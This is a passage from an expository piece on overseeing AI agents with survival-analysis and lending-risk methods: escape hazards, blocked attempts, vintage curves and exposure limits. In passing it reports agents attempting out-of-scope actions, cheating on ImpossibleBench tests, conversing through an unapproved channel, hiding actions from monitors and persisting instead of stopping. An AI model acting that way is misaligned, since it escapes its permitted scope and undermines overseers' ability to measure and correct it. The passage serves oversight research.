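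The size of the error depends on how common the competing events are. Satagopan and colleagues followed 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease, of whom 120 developed a blood cancer and 199 died without one. Censoring those deaths raised the estimated risk of cancer by age 40 from 31.8% to 47.8%. Among 305 women with breast cancer, only 25 died of other causes, and censoring them raised the estimated 15-year risk of death from breast cancer from 17.6% to 18.6%. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018) combined 55 medical studies and found censored estimates were 1.41 times as high as the correct ones on average, and 2.36 times as high where competing events were common. *The C-index illusion* (Da Silva and Alvares, 2026) found the same upward bias in estimates of default on peer-to-peer loans when the analyst censored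 early repayments. The error could be large for agents too, because a useful agent finishes most of its runs, which makes completion a common competing event.

An overseer comparing two agents needs both the hazard and the cumulative incidence, because they can lead to different conclusions. Austin and colleagues found that, among heart-failure patients who were still alive, cancer made almost no difference to the rate of cardiac death. Yet patients with cancer were clearly less likely to die of heart disease eventually, presumably because more of them died of something else first. Similarly, an agent that works faster can have fewer escapes per run than a slower one with the same hazard at each attempt, so having fewer escapes doesn't show that it is more careful.

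### A model with several endings

Mohamed Aly Bouke applies this method to agents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. In his model, a run is a series of attempts up to a budget *K*, and each attempt can end the run in one of several ways. If the run is still going at attempt *t*, the chances are:

- *s*(*t*) that the agent completes the task within its permitted scope
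- *g*(*t*) that it stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person and then taking no further action
- *e*(*t*) that it escapes, meaning that one of its actions takes effect outside the permitted scope
- *d*(*t*) that a monitor ends the run, if there is a monitor with that power.

Let *h*(*t*) now stand for the sum of these four hazards. The chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

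*F*(*K*) = *e*(1) + *e*(2) × (1 − *h*(1)) + *e*(3) × (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) + …, up to attempt *K*.

Each term is the chance that the run gets through every earlier attempt without ending and then escapes. If the hazards are the same at every attempt, the terms form a geometric series, which adds up to

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

Bouke compares two agents that each have a budget of ten attempts and are as likely to complete the task as to escape. The first has a hazard of 0.01 for each ending, so *h* is 0.02 and the formula gives an escape risk of 9.1%, which the paper prints as 9.2%. The second has a hazard of 0.10 for each ending, and its escape risk is 44.6%. With an unlimited budget, both would escape in half their runs, since *e*/*h* is one half for each. The ratio of completions to escapes is therefore of little use for judging risk unless the overseer also knows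 the budget and how quickly runs end.

The formula also shows why safe stopping matters so much when a task is impossible. In that case *s* is zero, and if the agent never stops and no monitor intervenes, it will eventually escape, however small *e* is. With *e* at 0.01 and a budget of 100 attempts, the risk of escape is 63.4%. If the agent also has a 3% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the risk falls to 24.6%.

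Impossible tasks are common in public incident reports. Of the 22 reports Bouke reviewed, six involved tasks the agent could not complete within its scope. According to 13 of the 22, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help, and five did not mention stopping. Only one report made clear whether the agent had a way to stop. In one incident at OpenAI, agents discussed tasks with one another through an unapproved channel. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved and 7% from the other 700. If both figures refer to the same test, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

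### The largest budget that keeps the risk under a limit

An overseer who will accept an escape risk of at most *ε* can use the formula to find the largest allowable budget. With constant hazards, it is

*K*max = ln(1 − *εh*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down.

If *ε* is at least *e*/*h*, any budget is acceptable, because the risk never exceeds *e*/*h*. With a risk limit of 10%, the agent with hazards of 0.01 may make up to 11 attempts, and the agent with hazards of 0.10 may make only one. If the first agent also has a 3% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, its maximum rises from 11 to 13. With an 8% chance, it has no maximum, because *e*/*h* is then 0.01/0.10, which equals the 10% limit. The result is a maximum and not a recommended budget, because extra attempts can never lower the chance of an escape.

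Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but often inaccurate. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* found that an agent's hazard can change during a run. Loan default hazards also change. Lautier and colleagues found that subprime car loans still being paid after 42 to 48 months were about as safe as loans to the best borrowers. Suppose an agent never escapes in its first ten attempts but has a 5% chance of escaping on each later attempt. It would pass any ten-attempt test, but if runs could last 20 attempts and only an escape could end them sooner, it would escape in about 40% of them.

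*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that restarting an unfinished agent after a fixed number of steps isn't always better than letting it continue, whatever the number. Restarting tends to help if the completion hazard, the chance that an unfinished run finishes at the next step, falls over time. Continuing can be better if completions come late. An overseer needs hazards for each attempt before deciding how much budget to allow.

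When hazards vary, the overseer can add up the terms of *F*(*K*) one by one and stop at the last attempt that keeps the total under the limit. If the agent's behaviour depends on how many attempts it has left, this works only for the budget at which the hazards were measured. An agent that knows it has two attempts left might take more risks than one with twenty, so hazards from a short test may not apply to a longer run.

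Running several agents raises the risk further. If *N* agents work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − *F*(*K*))^*N*. If ten agents each have a 9.1% risk, their combined risk is about 62%. But agents that share a model or an environment may fail together, and the combined risk could be anywhere from 9.1% to about 91%. Bouke adds that agents which share their findings may also change one another's hazards, so an overseer can't assume ten agents are equivalent to one agent with ten times the budget.

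### Why blocked attempts belong in the log

Bouke writes the escape hazard as *e* = *a* × *b*, because an escape requires both an out-of-scope attempt by the agent, which has chance *a*, and an environment that lets such an attempt take effect, which has chance *b*. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so a log that lists only how runs ended will omit it.

Suppose two agents each make 1,000 attempts. The first tries to leave its scope on 10 of them and succeeds every time, so *a* is 1% and *b* is 100%. The second tries on 100 and the environment blocks 90 of those tries, so *a* and *b* are both 10%. Both agents have an escape hazard of 1%. If each also has a 1% chance of completing the task at each attempt, both have an escape risk of 9.1% over ten attempts. If the overseer then moves them to an environment that blocks nothing and they behave as before, the first agent's risk stays at 9.1%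 and the second's rises to 62.6%. The overseer could have seen this difference in advance only from a record of the blocked tries.

The condition that the agents behave as before matters because an agent may try more often in response to earlier failed attempts, or less often in an environment where it has little to gain. Bouke therefore presents the split as a description of one agent in one setting, not as a way to separate a fixed property of the agent from a fixed property of the environment.

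Tests show large gaps between what agents attempt and what they accomplish. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, which Bouke cites, reports that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation he cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A third evaluation compared low and maximal reasoning effort over 840 runs and recorded no unauthorised tool calls at either setting. The test environment blocked such calls, so their absence doesn't show whether the agents tried to make them. By a separate measure, the agents probed the rules more often at maximal effort in every condition.

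The split also helps an overseer choose a remedy. Training and clearer instructions mostly lower *a* or raise *g*, while tighter permissions and isolation mostly lower *b*. Halving either *a* or *b* halves the escape hazard. A limit on retries lowers *K*, and a monitor that can stop the run raises *d*. A monitor that only watches changes none of these quantities, though it can improve the record. If agents hide their actions from such a monitor, the overseer will underestimate both *a* and *e*.

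### What 102 evaluations recorded

Bouke checked whether existing tests of agents recorded enough to estimate these hazards. He found 102 multi-step evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 that measured behaviour such as unauthorised actions, stopping or persistence. Of these, 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification. Only 26 counted safe stopping as an outcome in its own right, and 20 did both.

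A result can be hard to interpret when safe stops are not recorded as a separate outcome. In *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for a human lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks. The agent may have stopped more often, or having the option may have made it less inclined to cheat. The published rates are consistent with either explanation because the benchmark did not count stops separately.

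In 79 of the 102 evaluations, the published results did not separate running out of budget from failure. This count includes evaluations that didn't mention the distinction. In the invented example, merging the two would group the 200 runs still going after two attempts with runs that had ended badly, so nobody could work out how many runs were still at risk at each attempt.

Other gaps make the evaluations hard to compare. Ninety evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, including tool calls, turns and minutes, and a hazard per tool call can't be compared directly with a hazard per minute. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and only 26 released any step-by-step records. None recorded everything the model needs. The closest was the 840-run test of reasoning effort, which lacked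 only a separate outcome for stopping.

Bouke was the main auditor, so these counts depend heavily on his reading. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing his answers. The two readers agreed in 87% of cases on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping, but in only 50% on what counted as an attempt. A further pass rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those with step-by-step records. The other 52 rely on a single reading. Bouke read only 67 of the 102 sources in full.

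The uncertainty affects the exact numbers more than the overall finding. Resolving unclear answers in the evaluations' favour raises the count for safe stopping from 26 to 38, or to 44 on the most generous reading, which is still less than half. Even then, no evaluation meets every condition. But Bouke based his questions on his own model, so an evaluation designed for another purpose could fail his audit and still serve that purpose well. He also has not yet used the full model to measure an agent, and he tested the estimator on a small local model only to check that the code worked.

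### Timeouts and unrecoverable failures in a robot benchmark

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a test of physical robots, distinguishes unfinished attempts from failed ones. One of four AI models controls a robot arm that moves objects from one bin to another, and the event of interest is a successful placement. If time runs out, the unfinished placement is right-censored, because the robot might still have succeeded. If the robot loses an object outside the workspace, or an operator has to stop it for safety, the attempt counts as finished, with a success time of infinity.

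Suppose a robot makes ten attempts. In the first 30 seconds, four succeed and four end with a lost object. The other two succeed by 60 seconds. Treating the four failed attempts as censored gives a success rate of 1 − (6/10) × (0/2), or 100%. Setting their success times to infinity keeps them in the group that has not yet succeeded, which gives the correct rate of 1 − (6/10) × (4/6), or 60%. The correction is the same as in the agent example, but here the event of interest is a success and the competing event is a failure.

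The distinction between timeouts and unrecoverable failures matters because a benchmark that merged them would mostly measure slowness. Timeouts were the most common way for an episode to end without full success, occurring in 64% to 89% of episodes depending on the model. Lost objects accounted for 3.5% to 5.7% of placements.

PhAIL combines lost objects and safety stops in a single curve, which hides differences between models. The ACT model had the highest rate of lost objects and no safety stops, while SmolVLA needed a safety stop in 12.2% of episodes. Arkhangelskiy therefore also reports the two rates separately. Bouke's model gives each ending its own curve. A stop counts as a failure when the overseer is measuring successful placements, but it can prevent harm when the overseer is measuring escapes.

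PhAIL's treatment of timeouts has a weakness that could also affect agents. Each episode has a fixed total time for several placements, so slow early placements leave less time for the last one. Placement times within an episode are strongly correlated, so the placements cut short are probably slower than average. This informative censoring creates a bias that Arkhangelskiy's confidence intervals, which resample whole episodes, do not remove. An overseer can avoid this by giving each task its own fixed budget.

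### The minimum log

Bouke proposes one row for each attempt, with the fields below. The right-hand column explains what an overseer can do with each.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Run, agent version, task and any group of related runs | To compare similar runs and allow for runs that may fail together |
| Whether the agent could complete the task within its scope | To identify tasks where *s* is zero |
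| Budget, and whether the agent knew it | To judge whether the hazards might apply to another budget |
| Attempt number, in a unit fixed in advance | To count the runs still at risk at each attempt |
| Result: completion, safe stop, escape, blocked attempt, stop by a monitor, continuation or other ending | To estimate a hazard for each ending |
| Whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect | To separate *a* from *b* |
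| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the system let it | To distinguish an agent that won't stop from one that can't |
| Whether a monitor was absent, only watching or ended the run | To separate *d* from the agent's own stopping |
| Any detection, recovery or stop after an escape | To record events that come after the run's first ending |
| Whether the run ended or exhausted its budget | To identify right-censored runs |
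| Location of the original record | To let someone else check the entries |

The field for attempts to stop is based on a real case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. The model then tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only how runs ended would omit these attempts and show only that the agent never stopped.

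An overseer concerned about delayed harm should record the date of each action and keep checking its consequences after the run ends. Repaying a loan ends the chance of default, but finishing a task doesn't end the chance that the agent's work will cause harm. Completion is a competing event for an escape during the run, but it may be the point from which to measure the time to an outage three months later.

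## Comparing batches of actions at the same age, as lenders do

Lenders group loans into vintages by when they were made, then compare the vintages at the same age. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, calls this vintage analysis. An overseer can compare an agent's monthly batches of actions in the same way.

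### Reading a vintage curve

A vintage chart has age along the bottom and the cumulative share of bad loans up the side. Each vintage has its own line, and younger vintages have shorter lines. In the invented example, January's line passes through 1%, 3%, 6%, 8.5% and 10%, and April's passes through 1.5%, 4.5% and 9% before it stops. April's line is higher at every age both batches have reached.

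Bank supervisors make such comparisons too. In *Subprime Mortgage Lending Faces the Test of a Slowing Economy* (2002), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, compared subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with a high risk of default) made in each year from 1997 to 2000. After 21 months, borrowers were seriously behind on 6.6% of the 2000 loans by value, compared with 5.4% for loans from 1997 and 4.5% for those from 1998 and 1999. After 12 months the figure had been below 2% for all four years, and most of the difference between them appeared later.

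The FDIC's percentages are shares of the loans still outstanding. Many borrowers with good records had just refinanced at lower rates and left the pool, which the FDIC notes may have exaggerated the rise for the 2000 loans. An overseer drawing a vintage curve can avoid this problem by always dividing by the original number of actions. Suppose 60 of an agent's 1,000 actions have done harm, and the team has since replaced 400 of the harmless ones. The harmful actions make up 6% of the original 1,000 but 10% of the 600 that remain.

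A curve can also look too good because the record of a problem was reset. The OCC's *Subprime Lending* (1999) warns that repeatedly "re-aging" overdue accounts, or returning them to current status before the borrower has paid everything owed, can hide how the loans are performing. Something similar happens when an agent rewrites its own faulty change and the log closes the old action and opens a new one. If the fault later causes an outage, the overseer should count the outage against the original batch.

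The definition of harm has to stay fixed too. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) tells examiners to allow for any change in when a bank writes off its losses, since that alone can change the loss figures. It also describes tracking the number of bad accounts and their value, because a trend may show up earlier in one than the other. For agents, that means plotting one curve for the number of harms and another for their cost.

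### Subprime mortgages before the 2007 crisis

American subprime lending shows that even a comparison at equal ages can mislead when outside conditions change. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007) randomly sampled one million loans made from 2001 to 2007, using a database that covered about 85% of the subprime mortgages that lenders had packaged and sold to investors. They recorded how old each loan was when its borrower first fell at least 60 days behind, and followed the loans for up to 17 months, the age of the oldest 2007 loans.

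Their model separates a loan's age from its vintage and from everything else they could measure. If *P* is the hazard of a first delinquency at age *t*, the model is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = effect of age *t* + effects of the borrower, the loan and the economy + effect of the vintage.

The third column below gives the combined effect of the measured factors, including credit scores, interest rates, unemployment and house prices. A value of 1.68 means that these factors raised the monthly odds of a first delinquency to 1.68 times those of an average loan in the sample. The last column gives the effect of the vintage itself, relative to 2001. Both columns show Demyanyk and Van Hemert's coefficients converted into multiples of the odds.

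| Year of loan | Loans in the database | Measured effects on the odds | Remaining vintage effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 452,000 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| 2002 | 737,000 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 2003 | 1,258,000 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| 2004 | 1,911,000 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
| 2005 | 2,274,000 | 0.91 | 1.78 |
| 2006 | 1,772,000 | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| 2007 | 316,000 | 1.75 | 1.95 |

The vintage effect rose every year, so a 2007 loan had nearly twice the odds of becoming delinquent in a given month as a comparable 2001 loan in comparable conditions. Only the last small rise, from 2006 to 2007, could easily be chance. In the unadjusted curves, however, the 2001 loans had the third-highest delinquency of the seven vintages and the 2003 loans the lowest, so lending appeared to be improving in the early years of the decline.

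Rising house prices hid much of the decline in loan quality, since a borrower whose house has gained value can refinance more easily. Compared with the average loan, price growth cut the odds of delinquency by about 15% for the 2004 loans, while weak prices raised them by 39% for the 2007 loans. Demyanyk and Van Hemert repeated the analysis using only data to the end of 2005 and found the same steady decline, so a lender who adjusted for house prices could have seen it more than a year before the crisis.

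Pooled figures were reassuring until very late. In August 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been "fairly stable". This was true of all outstanding fixed-rate loans taken together, but those made in 2006 were performing unusually badly. Demyanyk and Van Hemert explain that the pool was ageing because fixed-rate loans had become less popular, and that this masked the newer loans' poor performance.

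The vintage effect is whatever remains after the adjustments, so lenders' standards may not explain all of it. *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble* (Breeden and Canals-Cerdá, 2016) found a strong vintage effect in mortgages from 2000 to 2009 after the usual adjustments. The effect tracked consumer demand for mortgages, which suggests that the change was partly in who wanted to borrow. A new agent version may likewise look worse because people trust it with harder tasks, so an overseer should record each task's difficulty and type before attributing a difference between batches to the version.

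### How growth hides a high harm rate

Demyanyk and Van Hemert attribute the masking to house prices and do not measure the effect of growth in lending. But the number of new loans in their data rose fivefold between 2001 and 2005, and such growth usually makes a pooled rate look better because new loans have had little time to become delinquent. In their model, an average loan has about a 0.04% chance of first becoming delinquent in its third month and a 0.72% chance in its seventh.

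Supervisors knew of this problem well before the crisis. In its 1999 bulletin, the OCC warned of "the potential for rapid growth to mask performance". The problem later recurred in car lending. Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC* reports that 60-day delinquencies on car loans rose 8.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2014. Benhart, an OCC official, said growth in lending had obscured delinquency and loss rates as a percentage of total volume.

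An overseer can calculate the size of the effect from the development pattern, the share of all eventual harm that has appeared by each age. In the invented example the pattern is 10%, 30%, 60%, 85% and then 100%. If *n*(*a*) is the number of actions of age *a* and *F*(*a*) is the share of their eventual harm that has appeared, then

pooled rate = final rate × (sum of *n*(*a*) × *F*(*a*)) / (sum of *n*(*a*)).

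With twelve equal monthly batches, the youngest four have shown 10%, 30%, 60% and 85% of their harm and the other eight have shown all of it, so the pooled rate is 9.85/12, or 82%, of its final value. If the number of actions doubles every month instead, the newest batch makes up half of all actions, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The pooled rate is then about 0.50 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.125 × 60% + 0.0625 × 85% + 0.0625 × 100%, or 32%, of its final value.

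An agent that eventually does harm in 10% of its actions would show a pooled rate of 8.2% under steady use. An agent that eventually does harm in 20% would show only 6.3% if its use doubled every month, so it would look safer for as long as that growth continued. When growth stopped, its pooled rate would climb towards 20% even if its behaviour stayed the same.

The OCC's bulletin recommends a lagged report, which divides today's bad loans by the loans outstanding six months to a year earlier. An overseer could divide all harms found so far by the number of actions taken up to two months ago. If use is steady and the final rate is 10%, this gives 9.85%, which is close. If use doubles every month, it gives 12.6%, and a one-month lag gives 6.3%. A lagged report is useful as a quick check, but the best lag depends on how fast use is growing. Vintage curves are better because they don't require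 choosing a lag.

### Projecting version B to its final rate

Comparing batches at the same age doesn't give B's final rate, which also depends on how much harm is still to come. Insurers have a standard method for estimating the final total of claims that are still developing, called the chain ladder, which multiplies each batch's total so far by the growth that older batches showed at later ages.

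The growth from one age to the next is an age-to-age factor. To calculate it, the overseer adds up the harms at the later age across all batches that have reached it, and divides by the same batches' harms at the earlier age. Version A's batches give these factors:

- from month 1 to month 2, 90/30 = 3.00
- from month 2 to month 3, 180/90 = 2.00
- from month 3 to month 4, 255/180 = 1.417
- from month 4 to month 5, 200/170 = 1.176
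- from month 5 to month 6, 100/100 = 1.00.

April's batch has 90 harms at month three, so its projected final total is 90 × 1.417 × 1.176, or 150. May's batch has 45 at month two, so its total is also multiplied by 2.00, and June's has 15 at month one, so all the factors apply, multiplying it by 10. Both also come to 150. B's projected total is 450 harms from 3,000 actions, or 15%. For A, only March's batch is unfinished, and its 85 harms become 100, so A's final rate is 10%.

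The projection for the youngest batch is the least reliable. If June's batch had 19 harms instead of 15, which could easily happen by chance, its projected total would rise from 150 to 190. April's projected total would rise by the same amount only if its batch had about 24 more harms.

### When the harms only come sooner

The 15% depends on B's harms following A's schedule. If they instead come sooner and stop after the third month, each batch ends with 90 harms and B's final rate is 9%. B is then slightly safer than A, not 50% more harmful.

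| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A's schedule | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 12.75% | 15.0% |
| B with earlier harms | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Both rows match everything the overseer has seen by 30 June. More young actions would not help distinguish them, because the rows differ only at ages that no B action has reached. B's first two age-to-age factors, 3.00 and 2.00, are the same as A's, which is some reason to expect the later factors to match too, but B's harms could still stop early. They could also continue for longer than A's, in which case even 15% would be too low.

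The FDIC's mortgage figures show why close early agreement between vintages isn't enough. All four vintages had rates below 2% after a year, but by month 21 the rate for the 2000 loans was almost 50% higher than for those from 1998 and 1999. An overseer with only the first year of data would have had little warning of how far the vintages would diverge.

In the invented example, waiting one more month would largely settle the question. By the end of July, April's batch will be four months old. About 38 of April's actions will do harm in July if B follows A's schedule, and none will if the harms have stopped. Until then, the overseer should report both 9% and 15%, with the assumption behind each.

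### Age, start date and calendar month

Comparing batches at the same age removes the effect of age, but a later batch may still show more harm, either because the new model version is worse or because something changed while people were monitoring that batch. Loan outcomes depend on the time since the loan began, the lending standards when it began, and the economy in each month since. For an agent, the corresponding influences are the time since the action, the model version, and changes in monitoring or in the world, such as a new inspection tool or a wave of cyberattacks.

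No amount of data can fully separate the three without a further assumption, because any two determine the third. For example, an action taken in January is always in its third month in March. This is called the age-period-cohort problem, where the period is the calendar month and the cohort is the batch. The table below gives new harms per 1,000 actions for a different invented agent, which gets a new version every month.

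| Version released in | Harms found in January | In February | In March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| February | – | 20 | 20 |
| March | – | – | 40 |

One explanation is that every version is twice as harmful as the last and each action's risk stays the same as it gets older. Another is that all the versions are equally harmful, the risk halves with each month of age, and improved monitoring doubles the share of harms found each month. The number of harms found for the January version then stays at 10 because the halving and the doubling cancel out. Both explanations fit all six numbers exactly, but only the first is a reason to stop releasing new versions.

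The same thing happens with any steady trend. Suppose a model adds up the effects of age, batch and calendar month on a logarithmic scale. An analyst can add any constant slope to the age and batch effects and subtract it from the calendar effect without changing the predictions. A sudden change is easier to identify, because it affects every batch on the same date but at different ages.

The original example allows such a check. If monitoring had improved on 1 April and started to find 50% more harms, version A's older actions would have shown more harms from April onwards. But March's batch had 20 new harms in its second month, April, the same number as January's batch had in its second month, February. A general improvement in monitoring therefore doesn't explain B's higher rate. The check would miss an improvement that applied only to B's actions, for example because B keeps more detailed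 logs.

Lenders deal with the problem by measuring outside conditions directly. Demyanyk and Van Hemert use house prices and unemployment in their model instead of calendar dates, which assumes that these two measures capture what mattered about each month. The FDIC's manual describes a chronology log, a simpler aid that lists events such as recessions, policy changes and new marketing campaigns and helps managers explain shifts in performance. An overseer of AI actions could log changes to default settings, permissions, review rules and monitoring.

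Overseers of agents can also do better by keeping the old version running on a random share of tasks after the new one arrives. Actions by A and B that began in the same month are then the same age on every later date and face the same monitoring and outside events. If the overseer checks both equally carefully, any difference beyond chance must come from the versions. The drawback is that some tasks go to a version the developer believes is worse.

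### What a record with no harm can show

Before giving an agent more authority, an overseer will often want a period with no harm. Suppose the agent has taken 1,000 actions, each has been observed for one month, and none has done harm. If each action has probability *p* of doing harm within a month and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the one-month rate is below 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* harmless actions is 3/*n*.

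The limit on eventual harm is much higher. If only 10% of harm appears in the first month, a one-month rate of 0.3% corresponds to a final rate of 3%. The limit falls as the same 1,000 actions get older without showing any harm.

| Age of 1,000 actions with no harm | Share of eventual harm normally visible | Upper limit on the final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 3.0% |
| 2 months | 30% | 1.0% |
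| 3 months | 60% | 0.5% |
| 4 months | 85% | 0.35% |
| 5 months | 100% | 0.3% |

When actions have different ages, each counts in proportion to *F*(*a*), the share of its eventual harm that should have appeared by age *a*. If there are *n*(*a*) actions of each age, the upper limit on the final rate is about 3 divided by the sum of *n*(*a*) × *F*(*a*). For example, 1,000 clean actions at each of one, two and three months count as 100 + 300 + 600 = 1,000 fully observed actions, so the limit is 0.3%.

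By this formula, an overseer could get the same limit from 10,000 one-month-old actions as from 1,000 five-month-old ones. But the first result depends on assuming that 10% of harm appears within a month. If the true share is 1%, the limit from the young actions rises from 0.3% to 3%, while the limit from the old ones stays at 0.3% as long as five months is still enough time for the harm to appear. The Microsoft fix that ran for more than three months before causing an outage would have shown no harm in one-month records, however many the overseer had. The formula also fails if one repeated mistake affects many actions, since 1,000 copies of the same decision are closer to one test than to 1,000. And it covers only harms the overseer would have found, so unreported ones could make the true rate higher.

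### A rule for widening an agent's authority

These calculations lead to a rule that an overseer can write down before a trial begins. It has five parts.

1. Define the harm, the highest acceptable final rate, and the age by which earlier versions had shown most of their harm.
2. Give the agent the new authority for a fixed number of actions a month, and keep that number steady.
3. Compare its batches with those of the current version at equal ages, preferably with both versions running in the same months.
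4. Widen the authority only when the upper limit on the final rate is acceptable and at least one full batch has reached the age chosen in the first step.
5. Start a new record for each new kind of action, even if the model is the same.

Suppose the highest acceptable final rate of harm is 1%. A batch of 1,000 clean actions meets that limit after two months, when 30% of the harm should have appeared. But if the overseer has decided to wait until 85% should have appeared, the agent has to stay at its current level for another two months. The extra wait is a safeguard in case harm appears more slowly than expected.

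The overseer should be quicker to reduce authority, because a cumulative harm rate can't fall. April's batch has already reached 9%. If the highest acceptable rate is 5%, the overseer can restrict version B immediately, without knowing whether its final rate will be 9% or 15%. If the limit is 12%, the final rate could end up on either side of it, so it is reasonable to hold B's authority where it is until the end of July.

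Bank supervisors recommend similar caution with new products. In its bulletin, the OCC calls for limits on growth and volume, frequent checks early in a new business, and staff pay that never depends mainly on volume or growth. A team whose bonus depends on how many tasks it hands to an agent would have the same incentive to expand before the results are known. In its handbook, the OCC also advises banks to examine very profitable products as closely as unprofitable ones, since high revenue can hide problems until conditions change. An agent that saves a company a lot of money probably gets less scrutiny than one that performs poorly.

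### Exposure limits and provisions

While the overseer waits, the agent keeps acting, and unseen harm builds up. By 30 June, 150 harms from version B's actions were visible. If its final harm rate is 15%, the actions it had already taken will lead to another 300, and stopping the agent that day would not by itself prevent them. An exposure limit caps this hidden total.

With steady use, the hidden total is the number of actions a month times the final rate times the sum of 1 − *F*(*a*) over all ages. For the example's pattern, that sum is 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 2.15. If the overseer will accept at most 200 hidden harms and assumes a final rate of 15%, the agent may take up to 200/(0.15 × 2.15), or about 620, actions a month. If harm took twice as long to appear, the sum would roughly double and this limit would roughly halve.

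According to the OCC's handbook, when a group of loans approaches its limit, a bank's senior managers discuss the risk and alternatives such as cutting back or temporarily raising the limit. An oversight committee has to approve any increase before it goes to the board or a senior risk committee. The important feature for agents is that someone other than the team that benefits from the growth has to agree to it. A limit on the number of harms doesn't restrict how severe each one can be, so the overseer also needs to cap the damage a single action can do, for example by setting a maximum payment or a maximum number of servers changed at once.

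Banks also set aside money for losses that have not happened yet. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a bank normally sets aside enough from the start to cover the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If a loan's risk has risen significantly since it began, the bank must cover expected losses over the rest of the loan's life. Banks often use early signs such as missed payments to judge whether risk has risen that much. The basic calculation of expected loss multiplies the chance of default in each future period by the amount owed and the share of it the bank would lose, discounts the results to today's value, and adds them up.

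An overseer could count each action's expected lifetime harm as a cost in the month the agent acts. Suppose every action by version B saves $100 and every harm costs $1,000. June's 1,000 actions saved $100,000 and have caused 15 visible harms, so B appears to have gained $85,000. If the final harm rate is 15%, June's actions will cause 150 harms and B will have lost $50,000. If the final rate is 9%, they will cause 90 harms and B will have gained $10,000. Counting expected harm up front removes the apparent advantage of growing quickly, but whether the result is a gain or a loss depends on how B's harms emerge over time, which the overseer has not yet seen.

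Overseers should not copy the 12-month horizon directly, because harm from agents usually takes a different course from harm from a loan. The horizon would cover all the harm in the invented example, but it could miss a security flaw that attackers find after two years. There may also be no equivalent of a missed payment to warn that the risk has risen, which favours lifetime provisions from the start. Provisions only work for harms that money can repair. For other harms, the overseer has to limit exposure or prevent the action altogether.

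### When versions change before their batches mature

A practical problem with this method is that developers often replace a version before any of its batches is complete, as happened to version A. The overseer can partly solve this by estimating the development pattern from all earlier versions together, and using the new version's early harms only to judge whether it is better or worse than the earlier ones. Retired versions are especially useful for this because their actions remain in place and the consequences keep emerging, so the overseer should continue to check those actions after a version is retired.

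At version A's rates, version B's three batches would have shown 100 harms by 30 June (60 + 30 + 10). They showed 150, so the ratio of observed to expected harms is 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.9 if the actions are independent.

Earlier in B's life the evidence is much weaker, so the overseer can use the history of other versions to make the estimate more stable. Suppose past versions differed from the average by about 25% in either direction, and that A was an average version. The overseer can represent this history as 16 harms observed where 16 were expected, then add B's figures. (This is a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, combined with a Poisson count.) At the end of April, B had 15 harms where A's record predicted 10, so the estimated ratio is (16 + 15)/(16 + 10), or 1.19. By the end of June it is (16 + 150)/(16 + 100), or 1.43. The April estimate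 is still fairly close to the historical average, but the June estimate depends mostly on B's own record.

Pooling the harm rates of all versions into one figure would hide a decline, much as the pooled mortgage figures did. The overseer can instead pool only the development pattern and keep a separate level of harm for each version. This assumes that the timing carries over from one version to another, and if it doesn't, the projection could turn B's 9% into a mistaken 15%. The overseer can test the assumption on retired versions by projecting each one from its first three months and comparing the result with what eventually happened.

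That test is of little use for judging a new version that does something its predecessors never did. If earlier versions only edited code and the new one can also move money, their records contain no information about how long it takes to discover a bad payment. The overseer has no history to pool, and has to start with a low exposure limit and a small number of actions, then wait for the first batch to mature.

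## Consequences that are reported late or never seen

The calculations so far assume that an overseer records each harm as soon as it happens. In practice, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an action and tell the overseer. Each step takes time, and some harms are never recorded.

### The delay before harm and the delay after it

*Reporting delay* is the time between a harmful event and its appearance in the overseer's records. Microsoft's gateway fix did no harm for more than three months, but the outage was obvious once it began. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the harm usually happens within minutes of the action, but weeks can pass before anyone detects it and more weeks before anyone discloses it.

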